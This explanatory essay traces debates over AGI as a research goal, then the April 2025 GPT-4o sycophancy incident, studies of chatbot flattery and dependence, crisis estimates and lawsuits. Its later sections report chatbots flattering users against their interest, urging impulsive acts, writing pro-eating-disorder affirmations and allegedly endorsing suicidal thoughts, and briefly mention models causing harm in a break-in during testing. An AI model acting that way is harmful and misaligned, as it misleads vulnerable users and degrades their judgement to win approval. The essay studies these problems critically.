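Sutskever was less sure of the plan by November 2025. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in avoiding the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because he thought people, even most of those who work on AI, find it hard to imagine systems that don't yet exist. He said reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it. He expected that once AI systems began to feel powerful, the companies building them would become much more cautious about safety, and governments and the public would want to act.

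He also imagined superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor, whereas most people picture a mind that can already do every job. The system he imagined would learn partly by trial and error after its release, so even a company that sold nothing beforehand would have to introduce it gradually.

This brought Sutskever close to the case OpenAI had made in 2023, but he was arguing mainly for showing people AI, which a company can do without selling it. A public demonstration might convince a government that AI is powerful, but it would reveal fewer faults than a million conversations a day would.

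SSI has not formally abandoned its original plan. When Nvidia invested in July 2026 and agreed to supply enough chips to increase SSI's computing power tenfold, NVIDIA's (2026) announcement still described SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product". A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch, and that one of them said a first model was only days away. SSI does not appear to have released one by early December. It had no customers to press it for products, but by then it had taken $7 billion from investors, who can also apply commercial pressure.

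### Inflection and Character.AI

Two other start-ups began with products that millions of people used. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Its product, Pi, was a personal assistant meant to be kind and easy to talk to. Suleyman said that Pi did not write computer code, and he thought no chatbot should tell people how to vote. A reader of the 2023 interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* replied that the claim about code was trivial to disprove. Developers of broadly trained models can control which abilities they advertise more easily than which abilities the models have.

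Inflection's modest product required enormous models. Suleyman said the company would train models 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether this would speed up the race that Suleyman's book warned about. Suleyman answered that others would build such models anyway, that training at this scale was not dangerous in itself, and that taking part gave him a say in the rules. He promised to step back from dangerous abilities such as self-improvement when necessary. The same reader objected that only a handful of companies were racing, so their leaders could at least try to agree to slow down before declaring it hopeless. Suleyman's first answer is much like what Altman told Musk in 2015, that somebody would build AI regardless, so a founder can evidently give it whether building a friendly assistant or AGI.

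Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and by March 2024 Pi had about a million daily users. The company said its latest model came close to GPT-4's performance after training with 40 per cent as much computing power. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Inflection then turned to selling AI to businesses. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI and later set out the company's plan for humanist superintelligence.

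Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built there. Shazeer had helped invent the attention-based design behind modern language models. Their product let people talk to invented characters, so a made-up answer did little harm to the product and could even improve it. Shazeer wanted Character.AI to put both AGI and its product first. He expected each to help the other, since a better general model would make the characters better companions and paying users would help fund the model.

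In August 2024, Google hired both founders of Character.AI and some of their researchers, and licensed the company's technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its product but began to rely more on other developers' models. Its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said in 2025 that the company had given up the founders' aim of building AGI. It still had about 20 million monthly users and faced lawsuits over harm to some of the younger ones.

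Character.AI changed its goal, but its characters still ran on general-purpose models. The company stopped competing to train those models and became a customer for them. Shazeer returned to Google to help lead Gemini, so his work on general models continued with far more money behind it.

Both histories suggest that a popular chatbot could not pay for frontier training in 2024. Most people used Pi and Character.AI without paying, while each new generation of models cost several times as much as the last. Microsoft and Google could cover that cost from software and advertising. But neither start-up was a clear test of whether a company can survive with only a product goal, because Shazeer wanted AGI from the beginning and Suleyman was planning some of the largest training runs in the world. The two cases also don't show that a firmer commitment to AGI would have saved the start-ups. OpenAI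 had that commitment and was losing billions, and it survived because investors kept funding it. They may have been attracted by the promise of AGI, by ChatGPT's far larger audience or by both.

The answer also depends on which frontier a company wants to reach. Midjourney, which makes images from written descriptions, has funded itself through subscriptions, without outside investors, and has stayed among the leaders in its field for years. It never had to train a model that could also write software, pass a law exam and give medical advice.

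## 2025: researchers argue that AGI should not be the field's goal

In 2025 sixteen researchers argued, on scientific and social grounds, that the whole field should give up the goal of building AGI, which Character.AI had dropped for commercial reasons. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* was a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. Most of the sixteen worked at universities and non-profit groups, but two were at Google and two at Hugging Face. Three of them, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, had argued the year before that nobody can define general intelligence without deciding what to value. In the 2025 paper, they and their colleagues examined how pursuing such a disputed goal affects research.

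### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing research goals well. Researchers can fall into any of them without mentioning AGI, but the paper argues that talk of AGI makes them all worse.

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use one word for different aims. Suppose a university, a chipmaker and a government ministry agree to speed up progress towards AGI. The university means a machine that learns the way a child does, the chipmaker means software that can start a billion-dollar business, and the ministry means a system that can do most paid work. They may not notice the disagreement until they have spent the money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to disagreement itself. Researchers also disagree about what fairness and privacy mean, but they know they disagree and argue about it openly.

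Vague concepts also let researchers claim more than they have measured, which the paper calls "supercharging bad science". In 2022, for example, one team built a model that could connect particular objects with a wider visual setting, and presented this as evidence of imagination. The team used the everyday word without asking whether the model's ability matched the human one. Such a claim is hard to refute because nobody has said what result would count against it. Many AI papers have a milder form of the problem, in which researchers try a method, find that it scores well, and then report the experiment as though they had set out to test a prediction.

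"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a decision about what matters as a purely technical one. One of the paper's examples is "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It adds up how well a program would do in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight, so ten more bits make it count for about a thousandth as much. A hospital ward takes vastly more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, so looking after patients adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter may have had good mathematical reasons for the weighting, but anyone who uses the score to set research goals is accepting a judgement about which abilities count.

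A "goal lottery" occurs when a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives instead of merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say this happened with OpenAI's definition of AGI, which counts only work that earns money. They are also sceptical of ARC, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its supporters hoped it would encourage new approaches, but it became another leaderboard on which companies compete. The paper's historical example is the long neglect of neural networks while industry spent heavily on expert systems. That example fits poorly with the paper's case for specific goals, since the goals of expert systems were among the most specific in the field's history.

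"Generality debt" consists of decisions about a system's use that are put off because the system is supposed to be general. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that programmers store up when they take shortcuts. A hospital that buys a program for reading chest X-rays has to say which patients and scanners it is for, and can then test it under those conditions. If the hospital buys a general-purpose model instead, it can put off those decisions, assuming the model will cope with whatever comes up, but somebody still has to make them eventually, perhaps after a mistake. Calling the model "general" does little to settle them, because the paper finds eight meanings for the word in machine learning, including the range of tasks a system can do, the range of data it accepts, and its success on data unlike anything in its training.

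The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving out people who will have to live with a system or who know its subject. In 2015 photo software mistook Black people for gorillas, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the problem persisted more than eight years later. They argue that AGI makes exclusion worse because its developers promise a system for everybody in every profession, while only a few companies can afford to build one. They seem right about the cost. But the photo software had a narrow, clearly stated job, so a specific goal evidently does not ensure that developers consult the right people.

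The paper is more convincing about the traps than about how much AGI contributes to them. Most of its examples would have happened even if researchers had never used the term "AGI", and benchmarks alone may explain much of the convergence on deep learning.

### Specific goals, and more than one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. The first is that researchers should state their goals in highly specific language. "Improve medicine with AI" would not be enough, but "halve the number of missed pneumonia cases in hospitals without a radiologist" might be. Outsiders could then judge whether the goal was worth pursuing, and later whether the researchers had reached it. The paper uses the term "conceptual arbitrage" for what happens when a goal is vague: developers decide what it means through the details of what they build, while everyone else may still believe that the system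 does something different.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recommend that the field pursue many goals by many methods, and divide its computing power more evenly among them. They allow that a single goal is sometimes necessary, as it may be in responding to climate change, but they don't think a research field should start from that assumption. However, if the most useful abilities appear only in very large models, splitting the computing power evenly among ten groups could produce ten weak models. Academic researchers answer that they cannot explore other approaches properly while nearly all the computing power goes to one.

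The remaining recommendation is to involve more people in choosing goals, including users, specialists from other fields, people the results will affect, and the workers who label the data. This would probably help most with specific goals, since a nurse, for example, can say more about what a pneumonia detector should do on a night shift than about what general intelligence should be.

The paper responds at length to the objection that AGI is a good goal that people have defined badly, and that it only needs a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind's 2023 scale, with its levels of performance and generality, avoids some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the rest. They give three reasons for dropping the goal anyway. First, people often adopt AGI because they want one unifying vision for the field, and a better definition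 would still leave the field with a single vision. Second, people attach so many hopes and fears to the words "intelligence" and "general" that careful definitions will not stop them from using the words to ask for money and power. Third, researchers who concentrate on a technology tend to lose sight of the people it is for.

If the field insists on a common goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI could already accept it, since its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They reply in effect that there are established ways to tell whether a technology meets the needs of patients or consumers. That is true only once someone has specified which people and which needs, so their fallback goal depends on their first recommendation.

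### What 475 researchers said

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The panel also surveyed the wider community, and 475 people responded. About 67 per cent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Critics of the AGI goal often quote two results. About 77 per cent of respondents put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", and 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

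The 77 per cent figure is weaker evidence against pursuing AGI than it seems. The other 23 per cent chose the direct pursuit of AGI, so respondents apparently had to pick one option, although the two are compatible. An OpenAI researcher who strongly wanted AGI could sincerely choose the majority's option, because hardly anyone favours unacceptable risk. That option also doesn't mention specific benefits, so choosing it doesn't imply support for building diagnostic tools, for example. According to TechSpot, 70 per cent of respondents opposed halting AGI research, so most evidently wanted it to continue, with safety given priority over speed.

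It is also unclear how many people the percentages represent. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and 31 per cent chose robotics, 36 per cent hype and just over 55 per cent reasoning. If a similar share chose AGI, between about 150 and 260 people answered those questions. A random sample of that size would be enough for a decent poll, but people with strong views on AGI are probably more likely to choose questions about it. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* nevertheless presented the result as the verdict of a panel of hundreds of researchers.

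A survey like this can show that AI researchers are not united behind AGI as a goal, but not what share of them reject it. It also provides little evidence about the views of the people who train the largest models, most of whom work for companies.

A much larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed views. It analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. The survey went to almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers online, but fewer than one in twelve completed it, so it too may over-represent people with strong opinions. Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest took neither side. A majority thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Asked how governments should change their funding, respondents clearly preferred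 healthcare and education to military AI. Many researchers therefore seem to expect AGI but still want public money to go to specific benefits.

The judgement about scaling was a forecast, and later events count against it. Respondents doubted more than the value of extra computing power, and many thought that neural networks were the wrong foundation. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 per cent estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. Eighteen months later GPT-6 Astra, still a large neural network, had helped improve a result about prime numbers, and OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI.

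The 76 per cent can reasonably be defended on the grounds that Astra's abilities are uneven, or that its makers did more than scale up the methods of early 2025, because the survey's summary leaves the meanings of "AGI" and "current approaches" open. But anyone who took the result to mean that those methods were close to their limit was mistaken. Researchers' forecasts had changed quickly before, too. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey only a year before.

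### Why no milestone might matter

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it makes little difference whether scaling leads to AGI. In a 2024 book, they compared using the word "AI" to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, lorries and nuclear submarines, a comparison that AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* repeats. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, which changed the world, rather than as a new species that might take it over. They use "normal technology" as a description of AI now, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

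Their main argument is that the effects of AI lag behind its abilities. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes the stages in between. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. A few people adopt the products early, perhaps to write simple apps for themselves, and only later do organisations and habits adapt. Even a model that diagnosed pneumonia perfectly on release would still have to become a product, satisfy regulators, connect to patients' records and fit into a ward's routine. Each of these steps takes time, and a better model shortens only some of them.

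This is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect no AGI milestone to matter much. *AGI is not a milestone*, which they published after OpenAI's o3 model revived the argument about whether AGI had arrived, points out that such a momentous event should be obvious when it happens. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses, governments or anyone else. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 fits this argument well, since it triggered no contract terms and presumably did not change how hospitals operated the next day.

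If benefits arrive slowly and through many organisations, the first company to build AGI gains a lead in only one stage of a long process, and rivals have time to catch up. Without a decisive advantage to win, companies have less reason to take risks with safety. The argument also supports choosing specific goals, because much of the remaining work is in hospitals and schools and differs from one to the next.

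Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They conclude that societies have many chances to shape AI's effects and can worry less about how fast its abilities grow. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this, because OpenAI's models did the harm during testing. If any test with internet access counts as deployment, then regulating deployment would mean regulating the laboratory.

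Some thresholds have also led to immediate action. The American government asked companies to restrict models because of their hacking abilities, before most organisations could adopt them. These thresholds concerned hacking rather than AGI, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about AGI and still underestimate how suddenly a particular ability can matter. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, also points out that a slow effect on the economy does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Electricity also spread slowly, but unlike AI it could not do research to improve itself.

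### AGI as hype and as a source of authority

Sociologists and other scholars of technology have instead asked what talk of AGI does for the people who use it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements by Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, as well as OpenAI documents and public letters about AI risk. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" to mean promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date. Nobody can check these promises now, so investors can go on believing them, whereas ordinary hype about a product fades if the product disappoints.

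The study lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep this going. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. On timing, Legg in 2011 put the chance of AGI by 2028 at one half. In late 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, and Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later. Investors have to hurry in case AGI is near, and nobody can complain that it has not arrived, because it may be far off.

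Belsunces Gonçalves notes that it is harder for a narrowly defined technology, such as insulin, to recover from failure because everyone can see what it was supposed to do. Critics of AGI would call this an advantage for the public, but it is also a reason why a company raising money might prefer a broader promise like AGI.

The study's weakness is that almost anything seems to confirm its theory. Early and late predicted dates, hopes and warnings, and demands for and against regulation all count as signs of deep hype. Some of the predictions are also easier to check than the theory implies. Legg named a year, and by late 2026 his estimate looked rather good. The study also misdates the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, placing it six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, when it came out about eight weeks before.

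Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks more closely at fewer texts, comparing Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The two men run competing companies and published the essays within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both, although Altman's essay is short and confident and Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications.

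Amodei and Altman both distance themselves from hype and then make enormous promises. Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the end of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Both also present AGI as the next stage of history instead of something that particular companies have decided to build. Altman reduces decades of disputed research and investment to the words "deep learning worked". Both mention risks only briefly. Altman, for example, compares people who fear for their jobs to lamplighters who could not imagine modern prosperity. Both describe a future that seems to require a company like theirs but hardly mention the company, and Amodei's essay names Anthropic only twice.

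Barkett argues that two rivals with good reasons to sound different sound alike because of the position they occupy. Private companies in this way gain a say over everyone's future that governments would have to justify to voters. The close reading is persuasive, but the explanation needs a comparison with optimistic essays by people who do not run AI companies, which Barkett does not make. If a vaccine researcher writes in the same way, the style may be typical of the genre. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure could be part of the explanation, and that the essays alone can't show whether readers were convinced. Amodei's essay also complicates the case for specific goals, because it largely promises specific benefits, such as preventing Alzheimer's disease, and so a company can evidently name such benefits and still claim the same authority.

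The belief that AGI is inevitable may matter more than any single promise about it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" that gives governments an excuse to do nothing about AI already in use. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who consider AGI inevitable are much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They are also less likely to name hype as their greatest worry, at 2 per cent against 10 per cent of those who reject inevitability. The survey can't show whether believing that AGI is coming makes people want to hurry or whether enthusiasm for AI leads to both.

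The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* came out in 2025, argue that the term AGI serves to avoid accountability. A company that promises AGI could always say that the important results are still to come, an excuse it wouldn't have if it had promised a pneumonia detector that failed. Talk of machine minds could also make it easier to blame the machine, as Air Canada unsuccessfully tried to do with its chatbot, although nobody had called that chatbot AGI. Bender and Hanna's argument explains the term's effects better than people's motives for using it, since OpenAI's founders wrote anxiously about AGI in private emails in 2015, when they had no product to be held accountable for.

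### Whether the vague goal worked

The strongest reply to all these critics is that pursuing AGI produced things people use. GPT-2 could translate and summarise although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, and the same approach on a much larger scale led to ChatGPT and then Astra. A planner in 2018 who followed the advice of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues might have funded separate projects for translation, summaries and programming, each with a clear goal and its own test, and missed the method that did all three. On this view, generality may be a by-product of usefulness, because language, reasoning and background knowledge help with nearly every task, and learning them once is more efficient than learning them separately for each task.

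A vague goal can also protect research that has no application yet. Investors who wanted a product in 2018 had little reason to pay for a program that continued sentences, but investors who believed in AGI had a reason to. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues instead address a much easier objection, that AGI needs a better definition.

Critics can answer that the success of broad training does not show that the goal of AGI worked. Engineers at OpenAI worked day to day on a very specific target, which was to predict the next piece of text more accurately. In 2020 the company published evidence that accuracy improved predictably as models grew. Belsunces Gonçalves treats that paper as making the AGI story more believable, but other laboratories could also test its claim. A company that wanted only a good general assistant might have followed the same evidence to the same models. The network design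 behind those models came from work on translation, which is the kind of specific goal the critics favor.

The successes are also easier to remember than the failures. Goertzel and others pursued AGI under that name for years before 2018, with the same vague goal and few useful results. The later successes seem to have differed in method, data and money. Belief in AGI helped raise the money, so the goal probably deserves some credit, though nobody can say how much without knowing what investors would have funded otherwise.

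Even if AGI was a useful goal in 2018, the case for keeping it is weaker now. Specific aims for language models were hard to name then because nobody knew what the models would be good at. Hundreds of millions of people now ask them health questions, so a developer can choose an aim such as fewer missed diagnoses and measure progress towards it, while still training the model as broadly as before.

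## 2025 to 2026: harm from products tuned to please

A chatbot company could measure how many diagnoses its model misses, but asking users whether they liked the answer is much easier. The threat of losing customers makes product goals safer only if people can tell when a product has failed them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and the people who tried it before the launch had liked it.

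### How approval becomes flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate or works against the user's interest. One cause is the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company gives the model a prompt, scores its replies on several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

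These signals sometimes conflict. For example, a user might ask whether to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. One reply warns against it and another encourages it. The warning scores higher on the developer's main signal, but users prefer the encouragement.

| Reply | Main signal | Users' rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
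| Warning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Encouragement | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the warning when ratings count for a fifth of the total, but the encouragement when they count for half. The replies are the same in both cases, and nobody at the company has decided that flattery is good. The timing makes this worse, because the user rates the reply within seconds and the restaurant may take a year to fail. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the result as replies that look better to the people judging them without being better.

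### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Automated tests of the combined model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were already researching emotional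 reliance.

The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some of them thought that this model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took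 about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about product goals. The product goal caused the fault fairly directly, since OpenAI trained the model on users' approval and then put that approval ahead of its experts' judgment. But public use also exposed, within three days, a fault that every formal test had missed, and the company could undo it. OpenAI had promised in 2023 that early release would work this way. A laboratory without customers would have had neither this chance to find the fault nor customers' ratings to train on.

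The A/B test complicates the case for public use, because it was itself a form of public use and its results were misleading. It recorded people's reactions only as ratings, preferences and usage figures, whereas after the launch people could explain what was wrong. Releasing a model therefore seems to help much more when the company reads complaints than when it only tracks those figures.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over faults in behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus, although many people had begun to use ChatGPT for it. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but it could still miss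 harm, because a person who has come to depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

### Milder flattery and people's judgement

The April update was easy to notice because it was extreme. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for ordinary levels of flattery in 11 leading models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers gave the models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do, and counted how often the replies endorsed the person's actions. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did.

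Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with those writers 51 per cent of the time. The comparable human figure is zero only because the researchers selected the posts this way, and Reddit's voters are not always right. Still, some of the models' answers are hard to defend. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

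Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how such replies affect readers. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

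| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare the average ratings of people who received flattering replies with those of people who received non-flattering ones. A warm, human-sounding tone made no significant difference to these effects. Telling participants that the reply came from a person instead of an AI also made no significant difference, so clearly labelling a chatbot as an AI would probably not protect its users.

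Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In two of the experiments, first described in a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher for quality. This preference is the strongest evidence against the idea that customers will correct a bad product, because people preferred the version that made their judgement worse.

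The experiments measured people's intentions just after a conversation, not whether they later apologised. The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where nobody could tell who had been in the wrong. Because the researchers compared two kinds of chatbot, the results don't show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than brooding alone or asking a loyal friend.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

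Researchers from MIT and OpenAI looked for effects over a longer period in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

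People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because they had become lonelier, and adjusting for their starting scores wouldn't account for that.

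The random assignment gives better evidence of cause, and its effects were small. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This was true even of the expressive voice, which might seem the likeliest to create an unhealthy attachment. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. But the expressive voice also increased usage, to an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. That makes the result less reassuring, because comparing people with equal usage leaves out any harm the voice did by increasing it.

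Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, since its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

### How many users are in crisis

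Severe harm could be too rare to show up in a trial of a thousand people and still affect many of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. The third column of the table shows those rates applied to the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 500 million | Fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than GPT-4o |
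|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 39% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 52% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 42% |

The last column is based on clinicians' grades of the two models' replies in difficult conversations. Pairs of clinicians agreed on which replies were good only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

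OpenAI acknowledges that the rates are very uncertain. If its software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would report a rate of 0.1 per cent even if nobody was in crisis. The software also misses some people in crisis, and the same person can appear in more than one row. Above all, the figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. Many people were suicidal before they used it, and some may have found help through it.

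OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies in these conversations that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent. A company can evidently reduce such harm considerably while still selling the product. But OpenAI published these figures two months after a family sued it over their son's death, so it was under legal pressure as well as pressure from customers.

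### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block conversations about self-harm but used it only to protect copyright. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published the same day, said the company was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. In court, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

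Both accounts could be true. A chatbot might recommend a helpline 100 times and still say something harmful elsewhere in months of conversation. The court would then have to decide what difference the chatbot made to someone already at risk.

Many more cases followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together 12 of them, in which plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). A federal case about a murder and suicide is going ahead separately because the judge found that a similar state case might not resolve every issue,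 according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. That reason implies nothing about whether OpenAI was at fault.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when it knew of dangers, particularly to children. They also allege that it deliberately used sycophancy and the imitation of human feeling to make people dependent, much as earlier lawsuits described the design of social media.

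The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over his suicide. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reports that in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The ruling did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

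In early December 2026, families were still trying to establish in the San Francisco court whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible at all. One is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. The cases already give companies a reason to be careful, but their allegations about what chatbots do have not yet been proven.

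### Who pays, and for what

A company's source of revenue should affect how much it gains from flattering users. Advertisers pay for attention, so a chatbot funded by advertising earns more the longer people talk. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they use a chatbot, and heavier use costs the company more in computing power. The most profitable subscribers therefore keep paying but rarely use it, though a little flattery may still help persuade people to renew. When a business buys a chatbot, the users are often other people. An insurer loses money if its assistant agrees with every mistaken claim, so it has a reason to test for accuracy, but a clothes shop may be happy with a chatbot that tells every customer a coat suits them.

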